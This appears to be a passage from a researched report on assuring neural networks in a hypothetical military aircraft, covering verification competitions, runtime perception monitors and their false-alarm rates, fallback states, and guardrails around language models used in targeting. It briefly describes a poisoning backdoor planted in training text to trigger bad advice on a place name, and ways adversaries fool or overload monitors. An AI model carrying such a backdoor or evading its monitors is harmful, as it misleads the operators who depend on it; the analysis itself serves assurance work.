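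The winner was α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters in each network | Time per question | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
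| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of ACAS Xu has become faster and more complete. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

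Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. The choice of questions partly explains this. Some VGG16 questions involve changing only a single pixel, while the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer set, had already removed the easy questions from that set. Architecture also matters. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Such products are harder for verifiers to bound than ReLUs.

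The competition's transformers are also far from practical ones. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification possible, and the models classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Another tool, ACT, returned a proof for all 200 questions about them. That result deserves caution because ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition. The α,β-CROWN team had also removed pictures with known counterexamples from the test set, so it can hardly expose a false proof.

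Regulators would have to trust the verifier as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would suit development assurance better than a verdict alone.

The largest network on the organisers' list is VGG16, as it was in the previous round, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The largest language models with published weights have around a trillion parameters, roughly 75 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

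So far, researchers have proved properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Its method bounds how attention in the first two layers behaves when the numbers representing the text change very slightly. In one test of the second layer, with changes of up to 0.001, the method certified 47.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for an established method. This is a large technical improvement, but it does not constrain the words that GPT-2 produces. According to *Beyond Red-Teaming*, errors accumulate so heavily across attention layers that bounds for whole language classifiers are usually too loose to be informative.

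Researchers disagree on how long this limit will last. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that exact solvers and bounding methods are limited to small networks so far, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Even then, someone would have to find a property that is both provable and worth proving. For example, proving that an attention pattern stays the same under a change of 0.001 would not show that a plan leaves enough fuel.

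### Smaller models and weaker guarantees

Developers can respond by verifying a smaller model. In distillation, they train a small model to reproduce a large model's outputs on many examples. A team could distil the planner's fuel estimates into a network that receives distance, load, altitude and wind, then try to prove that the network's estimate never falls when the distance rises.

Proofs of this kind are already practical. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with three networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate the remaining life of mechanical parts. The questions about these networks included whether the estimate moves in the right direction when an input changes. Seven tools settled all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. However, a proof about a small network does not carry over to the large one it was distilled from, so the aircraft must use the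 small one. Distillation also works only for parts of the task that can be expressed in a few numbers, which excludes weighing a commander's priorities.

Another competition set, safeNLP, attaches a small verifiable network to a language model. The language model converts a sentence into numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters decides, for example, whether the sentence asks for medical advice. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, drew a box around the resulting numbers and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions and found counterexamples to 662. Some of these counterexamples may be points in the box that no real sentence produces. A rewording the researchers did not generate may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof does not cover the language model's conversion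 of words into numbers.

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by penalising loose calculated bounds during training, but this lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained classifiers this way and measured their certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change.

| Pictures | Permitted change in brightness (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
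|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, and networks trained in the usual way classify well over 90% of its images correctly. An air force would be unlikely to accept a detector that misses far more trucks in exchange for a proof about changes in brightness too small for a person to notice. Verification was also slow. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 questions were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds, and those questions alone took about 35 days of computing time.

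A further option is to give up certainty. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, includes a method based on conformal prediction that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. In its simplest form, engineers measure the network's error on n examples and note the largest. If the next input comes from the same source as the examples, the chance that its error is larger still is at most

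1 / (n + 1).

With 999 examples, engineers can state a bound that the next input will exceed no more than once in 1,000 cases. This holds whatever the size of the network, so the method scales to large models. A bound of one in a billion would require about a billion examples, and assurance based on test hours has the same problem. The method also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the examples, which is no longer true if an enemy changes the inputs.

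Randomised smoothing can show that small changes to a known input will not alter a classifier's result. The system classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, and a clear majority guarantees this with high statistical confidence. *Beyond Red-Teaming* notes that the method scales to large transformers but requires developers to retrain the classifier with noise. Researchers have begun to propose probabilistic bounds for language models, for instance in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026).

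### Data and weights from outside suppliers

Under learning assurance, developers should derive their data requirements from the operational design domain (ODD) and trace the finished model back to the raw data. The supplier of a general language model collected its text before anyone thought of using the model to plan missions, so no ODD guided the collection. The volume of text is also a problem. If it runs to 10 trillion tokens, a reviewer reading 250 tokens a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read it. Reviewers could sample the text, but commercial suppliers rarely let outsiders see it.

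Models with published weights solve part of this problem. A defence ministry can freeze its own copy, run it on its own computers, test it for as long as it likes and be sure that the supplier will not change it. Verification tools and inspection of the model's internals also need the weights. But the ministry cannot tell from the weights which documents the model was trained on, or whether somebody tampered with them.

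The ministry could also buy evidence, for example through a contract that requires the supplier to keep records of its data sources, filters and training runs and to open them to a cleared auditor. A supplier that earns most of its money from civilian customers may decline, and nobody can recreate records that it never kept.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If the ministry fine-tunes the planner on 50 million tokens of its own reviewed mission plans, it can document every plan. But those tokens would be only one part in 200,000 of the total training data, and the rest of the model's behaviour would come from the original text. If an enemy had planted documents in that text to make the model give bad advice when a certain place name appears, fine-tuning on plans that never mention the place might not remove that behaviour.

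Frequent updates make all this evidence expensive to maintain. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* considers a target detector that must keep up with new camouflage, and concludes that repeating the full W-shaped lifecycle for each update would take too much time and money to be feasible. The concession is notable because Thales co-chairs the European working group drafting the learning assurance standard. Thales wants industry and approval authorities to develop a shorter process in which the amount of safety evidence given up for speed is stated openly and the remaining risk is reported to military command. The problem is worse for a purchased language model. A ministry that adopts each new commercial release within a month receives entirely new weights each time, and little of its evidence about the old ones carries over.

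### Benchmarks and interpretability

Developers without a specification, a proof or traceable data still have benchmark scores. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that current evaluation practice inflates these scores, and cites work by Cohen-Inger and colleagues in which high-scoring models relied on memorised cues from the benchmarks.

Suppose a planner scores 92% on a benchmark, and 60% of the questions had appeared in its training data. If it answered all of those correctly, its error rate on the new questions was 20%, compared with 8% overall. Even a benchmark with no questions from the training data is too small to measure rare failures, since 2,000 correct answers without an error only rule out an error rate above about 0.15%.

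Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal calculations to try to explain how it reaches its answers. An explanation could in principle cover inputs that nobody tested, which would make it more valuable than further testing. But many findings come from individual inputs and may not hold for similar ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tries to close this gap for inputs very close to the one examined. Researchers could also miss a dangerous mechanism in a model with a trillion parameters because they looked in the wrong place.

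Both kinds of evidence are more useful for finding faults than for showing that a model is reliable. If an analysis shows that the detector responds more to tyre tracks than to trucks, the developers can collect pictures of trucks on clean tarmac before the fault causes a miss. A benchmark can show that one planner makes ten times as many fuel errors as another. These results justify rejecting a model, choosing between two, or allowing one to draft plans that people will check, but they cannot justify a claim that a model fails less than once in 10 million hours.

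### What more money and time could change

Some of these limits would remain even with an unlimited budget. Nobody can write requirements that anticipate every future request, and no finite number of tests can show that a failure rate is zero.

NP-completeness does not make large networks impossible to verify. A network on a digital computer has a finite number of possible inputs of any given length, so a long enough calculation would settle any precise property. The theorem implies that some networks will take impractically long unless someone finds a fast method for 3-SAT, but it does not identify which ones. Better algorithms have already cut some ACAS Xu proofs from days to seconds. Faster computers help less. If each split doubles the work, a thousand times more computing power allows only about ten more splits.

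Other obstacles are matters of cost or choice. Suppliers could keep better records, authorities could agree on a shorter process for updates, and researchers could find tighter bounds for attention. Building a verifier is also becoming less work. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months.

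The sceptics are therefore right about a general-purpose planner that accepts free text and whose mistakes could kill. Developers cannot assure it to a high level with the methods that work for collision avoidance, and no foreseeable increase in computing power would supply the missing specification. Large models can still have a place in an assured system, because developers can use one to produce a small network, a table or a draft, and then assure that product or the program that checks it.

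### A medium-sized image detector

Models much smaller than language models have the same difficulties. Suppose the imaginary aircraft's target detector has 30 million parameters, which is common for its type. It lacks a complete specification, because nobody can define a truck in terms of pixels. Developers also can't test every possible input. They can list weather, height and viewing angle and test every pair of conditions, but each combination still includes countless different scenes.

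The evidence is mixed on whether tools could prove properties of the detector. It is smaller than VGG16, so parameter count alone does not rule out proof. The closest VNN-COMP benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of its 72 properties with an average time limit of five minutes per property. But that network takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, and a high-definition frame has about 770 times as many. On a Collins Aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs, tools found counterexamples to all six properties, so they proved none.

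The YOLO property also covers only some missed targets. It holds if at least one box in the output still identifies the original object after small changes to the picture. A network could meet this condition and still add a second box that marks a nearby bus as a launcher, so the property does not rule out false targets. It also does not cover vegetation draped over a launcher, which changes the picture far more than the proof allows.

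Verifiers may be more useful on such a detector for finding faults than for proving their absence. The traffic-sign classifiers in the competition were right on 82% to 96% of ordinary test pictures of German signs. But α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 properties, and for 36 of them it found a small change in brightness that made the network give a wrong answer. Developers of a target detector could add the altered pictures to their training data and look for a pattern in them.

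Benchmarks cannot show how often rare failures occur in the detector, just as they cannot for the planner. The detector's developers do have an advantage in tracing their data, since an air force can collect and label its own pictures and keep records of them. Many teams give up part of that advantage by starting from a network that somebody else trained on millions of pictures from the internet. Training from scratch would restore the traceability, but the air force would need far more pictures of its own, including pictures of enemy vehicles that it may rarely get to photograph.

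## Whether a monitor can detect failure in time and has a safe fallback

If the developers of the hypothetical aircraft cannot prove that its target detector is correct, they can try to detect its errors in flight. Runtime assurance works against ground collisions because the monitor can measure the danger and the backup can climb away. But no onboard instrument shows that an object in an image is a school bus. Even if a monitor detects the error, the aircraft still needs a safe action to switch to.

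### How perception monitors work

Conventional safety monitors compare measurements with rules that engineers wrote. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult for cameras because engineers have no straightforward alternative to a neural network to interpret an image. Developers therefore build perception monitors that rely on indirect signs that the network may be wrong.

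One sign is that the aircraft has left its operational design domain (ODD). Dario and colleagues built an ODD monitor for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The monitor uses navigation data on the aircraft's position and attitude, and rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles away or banked by more than 10 degrees. Engineers can write and verify such rules in the usual way, but they cover only what the sensors measure. The ODD also required clear daylight, which the monitor could not check because the dataset had no weather information. A network can also make mistakes well inside its ODD. On the imaginary aircraft, an ODD monitor would reject a picture taken from 4,000 metres but accept one from 2,000 metres in good light, even if the detector had marked a bus in it as a launcher.

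An out-of-distribution monitor compares each input with the training data. The one Dario and colleagues tested measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (how varied its pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in almost all the training images. It might reject a picture of a snow-covered field, but it would not reject an ordinary picture of a bus.

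A network can handle an unusual image correctly and fail on a familiar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argued that developers should judge monitors by the wrong answers they catch. Their experiments showed that very good results at detecting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contain examples that the network gets wrong.

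Other monitors estimate how uncertain the network is. The simplest use the confidence score a detector gives each object it marks. Developers can also train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ, or compare repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off each time. These methods tend to miss errors the network makes repeatedly with high confidence. Confidence scores also help little when the detector misses a launcher, because there may be no marked object to score.

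A consistency monitor compares successive images and flags implausible changes, such as a truck that disappears for one frame, turns into a bus or suddenly doubles in size. This catches errors that come and go between frames, but it misses persistent ones, such as a detector marking the same bus as a launcher in a hundred frames in a row.

The last option is to check the camera against another sensor. The laser-based monitor on Bansal and colleagues' driverless car comes with a guarantee that covers only whether an obstacle exists, and it does not classify the obstacle. That is enough for a car, which should avoid any obstacle, but a weapon must distinguish a bus from a launcher. Both are large solid objects with hot engines, so a laser scan or a heat reading alone may not tell them apart. The second sensor would need its own classifier, which would probably be another neural network with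 the same weaknesses.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring several things at once, including the sensor data, the context and the model's outputs. Dario and colleagues tested such a combination on 2,212 synthetic runway images. They added to the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors one that records the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and raises an alarm when new values fall outside it. The network was wrong on 20% of the images, under a strict rule for how closely it had to outline the runway.

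*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) also measured actual errors. Its monitor watches a network that finds road users in laser scans, and must raise an alarm when the network misses at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The monitor uses summaries of the network's internal values from four successive scans spanning 1.5 seconds.

Two other experiments tested the detection of unusual inputs instead. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares anomaly monitors for agents trained by trial and error. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) covers monitors that look for abnormal events in surveillance video.

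In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that set off an alarm. The percentages for Dario and colleagues are their published shares of all images divided by the shares of images that the network got wrong and right. The video percentage comes from a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second.

| Experiment | Monitor | What it had to detect | Detected | False alarms |
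|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues | ODD rules | Wrong answers | 23% | 20% |
| Dario and colleagues | Out-of-distribution | Wrong answers | 20% | 19% |
| Dario and colleagues | Internal values | Wrong answers | 20% | 8% |
| Dario and colleagues | All three | Wrong answers | 48% | 39% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Internal values over time, low threshold for alarms | Missed road users | 95% | 76% |
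| Yatbaz and colleagues | The same, higher threshold | Missed road users | 50% | 24% |
| *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* | Best of those compared | Unusual conditions | 95% | 13% |
| *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* | Median of all tests | Unusual events | 90% | about 89% |

The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors did little better than chance, since rejecting a fifth of the runway images at random would also catch a fifth of the errors. The monitor of internal values performed better. With all three running, the system rejected 41% of the images, and the network was still wrong on 18% of those it accepted, compared with 20% without any monitor. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate a framework, and a monitor should reject an image from outside the ODD even if the network reads it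 correctly. They still conclude that monitors of this kind reject too many inputs for safety-critical use.

The out-of-distribution monitor appeared to perform better when distortions were added to the images. With slight random noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images, even though the network's output was still correct for 68% of them. With a medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of the errors.

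The monitor in the driving experiment was also close to useless at the 95% setting, where 18% of its alarms were real, compared with 15% if it had raised an alarm on every scan. The network's confidence scores performed worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because scans with a missed object tend to be crowded, and a crowded scan usually contains another object that the network detects with high confidence. They present their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation and do not claim it can assure safety alone.

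The 13% in the reinforcement-learning experiment looks much better, but it measures the detection of anomalies, not how often the agent was about to do something wrong. An agent may cope with an anomaly, and it may also fail when there is none.

Training a monitor on the detector's own failures gives better results. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* for a network that finds people in photographs. Their monitor also passes each photograph through DINO, a general-purpose vision model. During training, the monitor learns to match the two models' internal descriptions when the detector has found everyone, so a mismatch suggests that the detector has missed someone.

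Given one random photograph in which the detector missed a person and one in which it did not, the new monitor gave the first a higher alarm score 93% of the time. Three standard out-of-distribution methods did so 52% to 54% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. With the monitor set to reject about 5% of the safe photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted ones, up from 64.3% without a monitor.

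The improvement was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the share of people found rose only from 66% to 71%. Across six kinds of unusual picture, including bad weather, cartoons and tattoos, the monitor's score fell to 80%. The monitor also needs many labelled examples of the detector's failures. Zimmermann and colleagues had about 64,000 photographs, but an air force may have few pictures of enemy launchers that its detector missed.

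### Why most alarms would be false

Dangerous errors may be much rarer in flight than in these experiments, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose the detector processes one million frames and makes a dangerous error in 100 of them. Suppose also that a monitor catches 95% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other frames, which is far better than any result in the table. It then gives

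100 × 95% = 95 true alarms and 999,900 × 1% ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and five dangerous errors trigger no alarm. At 30 frames a second, a million frames last just over nine hours, and the crew would get an alarm about every three seconds. People who have checked a hundred false alarms are likely to dismiss the next one without looking closely. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one frame in 10,000.

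Designers can improve these odds by using the monitor only when the aircraft is about to act. Suppose the detector marks a launcher in 2,000 of the million frames, and these include all 100 dangerous errors. If the monitor checks only those frames, it raises about 19 false alarms alongside the 95 true ones, so most alarms are real. This helps when the detector mistakes a bus for a launcher, but not when it misses a launcher, because it then marks nothing for the monitor to check.

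How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the alarm triggers. The crew may tolerate many false alarms if each one makes the aircraft take another picture from a different angle, but they won't if each one ends the mission. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) likewise concludes that developers must decide what matters most in use, such as few false alarms or a fast response, instead of choosing the monitor with the best overall score.

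### Catching the error soon enough

Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row removes some false alarms, but it also delays real ones. If the camera takes ten frames a second and the monitor waits for ten suspicious ones, the imaginary aircraft travels 250 metres before the alarm. The delay hardly matters if the operator has a minute to approve a target, but it may matter a great deal if the aircraft is approaching an airliner. Waiting may also not remove a false alarm whose cause persists, such as a barn that looks odd for as long as it is in view.

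A monitor can measure some errors directly, but only afterwards. If a network predicts where another aircraft will be in three seconds, the monitor must wait that long to compare the prediction with the true position. It must then determine whether a few large errors are due to chance or a lasting change. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off, since a stricter limit on false alarms often delays detection.

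It would be better to predict failures before they happen. Yatbaz and colleagues tested a version of their monitor that predicts whether the network will miss someone up to 2.5 seconds later. Its ranking score fell only slightly, from 69% for the current scan to 67%. But at 95% detection, false alarms rose from 83% to 87%, so the earlier warnings would not be much use. Some of the monitor's apparent ability to predict failures may also come from errors that last for several scans, because a monitor that detects a current miss will often be right about the next scan too.

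The better-performing monitor for finding missed people runs two large networks on every image, and its developers have not measured the delay this adds. They suggest running it once every few frames, which would save computing power but leave gaps between checks.

### Causes that defeat the detector and its monitor together

A monitor adds little if it fails whenever the detector does. The most obvious cause is a shared camera. Mud on the lens can hide a launcher from the detector and also remove the details the monitor needs to detect the miss. A separate sensor protects against this, provided it does not share a power supply, mounting or clock with the camera.

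Separate development protects less than it seems to. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that independently written versions of a program did not fail independently. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) repeats later theory's explanation that some inputs are hard for every version. For example, a launcher under camouflage netting is hard for any camera-based network, whoever trained it.

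The same paper describes a more complete failure in software that processes a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly independent checks imported the same constants, so both always applied the same meaning to a status code. Someone found the errors only after going back to the catalogue's own definitions. A detector and its monitor would have the same problem if both were trained on images in which labellers had marked a type of bus as a launcher.

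Shared training data are likely in military projects because pictures of military vehicles are scarce. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) examines how far public models and civilian drone images can make up for this shortage. Two teams that start from the same public model could produce networks with the same weaknesses. The researchers had to merge cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class to evaluate models trained on civilian data. A cross-check limited to that class could confirm that the aircraft has found a vehicle, but not that the vehicle is a launcher.

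Developers can measure how much different detectors' errors overlap. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes metrics that compare two or three detectors object by object, counting the errors they share and the errors that at least one of them makes. A team could use these metrics to choose the pair with the fewest shared errors, though the result would hold only for objects like those in the test pictures.

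Deception can defeat several sensors even when all of them work perfectly. An inflatable launcher with a heater and metal foil has the right shape for a camera, the right temperature for an infrared sensor and a strong radar echo. An out-of-distribution monitor would not flag it either, because it is built to look like a real launcher. Radar can also be jammed, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) includes resistance to electronic jamming among the requirements for recognising targets in radar images. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design an image to fool both their detector and DINO.

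An enemy can also attack the monitor alone. Smoke or coloured sheets might make every picture look unusual, causing the monitor to send the aircraft home. If that happened often, the crew might switch the monitor off.

### What the system can do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the response is safer than carrying on. Ground collision is the easy case because a climb removes the danger whatever caused it, and the pilot can usually resume the mission afterwards. Stopping a vehicle is similar but more disruptive. The older monitor that Bansal and colleagues tested can only trigger a full stop, so the car never finished its route when there was an obstacle in its lane. Stopping is still a good outcome on a civilian road, but it is not safe for an armoured vehicle in the open under artillery fire.

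For weapon release, the fallback is to withhold fire. This protects people on a bus that the detector has mistaken for a launcher, and the aircraft can hold fire indefinitely. It does not help when the detector has missed a real launcher, because the aircraft is already not firing. Withholding fire can also lead to deaths if the target is real, for example when soldiers under attack have asked for support. But the fallback is meant to prevent wrongful strikes, and those deaths would come from the enemy's attack.

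In air defence, withholding fire can cause the very deaths that the system exists to prevent. Suppose a radar operator has an object on the screen that is either an incoming missile or a friendly aircraft. Let p be the probability that it is a missile, M the number of people the missile would kill, and F the number on board the aircraft. If an interceptor always hits, firing kills (1 − p)F people on average and withholding kills pM. Firing costs fewer lives when

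p > F / (F + M).

If the missile would kill 30 people and the aircraft is a fighter with a crew of two, firing is expected to kill fewer people than holding fire when p, the probability that the object is a missile, is above 6%. If the aircraft is an airliner with 200 people on board, p must be above 87%. No single response is right every time the classifier is uncertain, because the better choice depends on what the object is, which the classifier has failed to establish. There is also little time for another look, since a missile first detected 20 kilometres away and flying at 800 m/s arrives in 25 seconds.

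A missile that has nearly reached its target may have no safe state at all. Suppose its seeker finds, just before impact, that the launcher ahead is a bus. If the missile flies at v = 300 m/s and can turn with a sideways acceleration of a = 10 g, its turning circle has a radius of r = v²/a, or about 920 metres. In t seconds it can move sideways by

r × (1 − cos(at/v)),

with the angle in radians. That is about 400 metres with three seconds left but only 50 metres with one second left. In a town, 50 metres may mean the building next door. Destroying the missile in the air would scatter debris and burning fuel over the same street.

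Losing the radio link creates a similar choice for an armed drone. The European Defence Agency lists as options continuing to the target, selecting a new one, hovering until the link returns and aborting the mission. Hovering avoids a wrongful strike only until the battery runs low or the enemy shoots the drone down. Continuing is reasonable if the target is a bridge that nobody is using, but the information behind that decision becomes less reliable every minute.

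### A person as the fallback

Many designs hand control to a human operator when the automation fails. The European Defence Agency describes a network of radars, cameras and microphones that covers a country's airspace and directs weapons against hostile drones. If parts of it fail, the operators have to work out what is happening by talking to one another, and the agency warns that the delay may lead to deaths. The agency wants operators to train with different combinations of failures, often enough that they can still make decisions without the system.

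People need time to take over from automation even when nothing is wrong. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car when they were not rushed. Military operators have different training, so these figures are only a rough guide. In that time, the imaginary aircraft in the 30-degree dive described earlier would lose 240 to 3,200 metres of altitude, while an automatic recovery would need only about 350 metres in total.

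Operators may also lack the information to judge what the automation is doing. The European Defence Agency notes that when a collision-avoidance system is based on reinforcement learning, it may be difficult to show the operator the whole manoeuvre in advance. The operator then has to judge from performance figures whether the manoeuvre will avoid the other aircraft.

Two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how little protection a human decision can add when time is short. On 23 March, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal from it. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18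 over Iraq and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the operators' training had focused on recognising general threats rather than identifying false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust its software. It also compared about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties with nine ballistic missile attacks. At that ratio, mistaking even one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false detections alongside the nine real attacks.

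The Patriot's classification software used written rules rather than a trained network, so the incidents are evidence more about the operators' position than about machine learning. The operators had the final decision, but little time and little information beyond what the system gave them. A person is a better fallback with more time and more independent information. An officer who has ten minutes to approve a strike and a separate report that a school bus uses the road every morning could well catch the detector's mistake, but probably would not with only five seconds to look at the same blurred image the detector used.

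### Creating a safe state before the mission

Supporters of runtime assurance reply that designers can plan the mission so that a safe fallback always exists. Crews who guide bombs with a laser sometimes choose an empty patch of ground beforehand and steer the bomb there if a civilian comes into view. A missile designer could do the same by requiring the seeker to confirm the target at least three seconds before impact and allowing attacks only where open ground lies within 400 metres. This would not help if someone walked into the target area in the last three seconds.

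Designers can also give the system degraded modes between full operation and shutdown. Zheng and colleagues want a detector to report "unknown" or a degraded status when it is outside its stated conditions, data are missing, its uncertainty is too high or its outputs contradict each other. On the imaginary aircraft, the first such report could lock the weapons while the detector continued to mark objects for analysts to examine later. If the camera then failed completely, the aircraft could fly home using its navigation sensors. Each step gives up part of the mission to remove a hazard that the remaining equipment can no longer control.

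Air defence commanders can also assign friendly aircraft to fixed corridors and forbid automatic fire into them, so that withholding fire is normally the right response there. They can place a second battery behind the first, which gives the first battery's operators more time before they have to fire. Neither measure works perfectly. For example, a damaged aircraft may leave its corridor, and an enemy missile may fly along one.

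Restrictions work best when they depend on something the system can measure directly. The European Defence Agency suggests instructing an autonomous weapon never to fire on people in a given area, so that it can destroy only infrastructure there. But the weapon would have to recognise people to follow this rule, and its monitor would have to detect when it failed to recognise them. The weapon would need only its position and a clock to follow a rule that it may arm only inside a surveyed two-kilometre square and only between two and four in the morning. Engineers can verify that rule, although they must also protect the position signal against jamming and false signals, and commanders must keep civilians out of the square.

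Such limits reduce what the weapon can do, and an enemy that discovers them can move its launchers outside the square. The limits are most practical against fixed targets, such as an airfield or a bridge, which commanders can study in advance. Commanders have much less to plan around when the target is a mobile launcher hiding among civilian traffic, which is also the kind of target for which an air force most wants a learned detector.

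## What guardrails around large language models can and cannot assure

The imaginary aircraft's language model drafts its plans hours before take-off, so people and software have more time to catch its errors than the target detector's. The guardrails around the planner can range from a dozen lines of verified code to a clause in a supplier's contract. How much protection they give is now a practical question, because language models already support military planning and targeting.

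### Language models in the war with Iran

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and documents on one map. Vision models mark possible targets on the map, and a user can select one, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, and order a strike. A language model answers questions in plain English, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. That model has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, although the Pentagon began removing it in 2026.

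The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. Officials have confirmed less. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven, and quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the campaign's commander, on "a variety of advanced AI tools". CSIS cites press reports for Claude's role in the war.

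The Pentagon's general use of Claude is better established. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats it as undisputed that the department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Nobody outside the military can say which strikes Claude influenced, and the military may not know either. A military spokesperson told Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

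### Permission limits and fixed checks

The strongest guardrail is to deny the model the means to do harm. Engineers can let the planner read maps and weather data and write to one folder of drafts, but give it no account on the system that sends orders to aircraft. The operating system and the network enforce these permissions whatever text the model produces, so engineers can verify them without examining the model. They can show that the planner cannot launch a mission through any connection they have identified. The permissions do not improve the planner's drafts, so an officer may still approve and send a flawed one.

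Fixed checks are ordinary code that examines the draft itself and always gives the same verdict on the same input. Code cannot reliably check a plan written as prose, so the planner must fill in a record with separate fields for waypoints, times, fuel and target position. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the software company MSBAI, describes a checker whose records also state the unit of every number. Units matter because landing with 700 kg of fuel meets a 600 kg minimum, but landing with 700 pounds (318 kg) does not.

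Checking a route takes a little geometry. Suppose the aircraft must stay out of a circular zone with centre C and radius r. On a straight leg from waypoint A to waypoint B, the point closest to the centre is

P = A + t(B − A), with t = (C − A) · (B − A) / |B − A|².

If t comes out below 0 or above 1, the closest point is A or B. The checker accepts the leg if

|P − C| ≥ r + e,

where e is the farthest the aircraft may stray from its planned line. Every point on the line is then at least r + e from the centre, so an aircraft that stays within e of the line cannot enter the zone.

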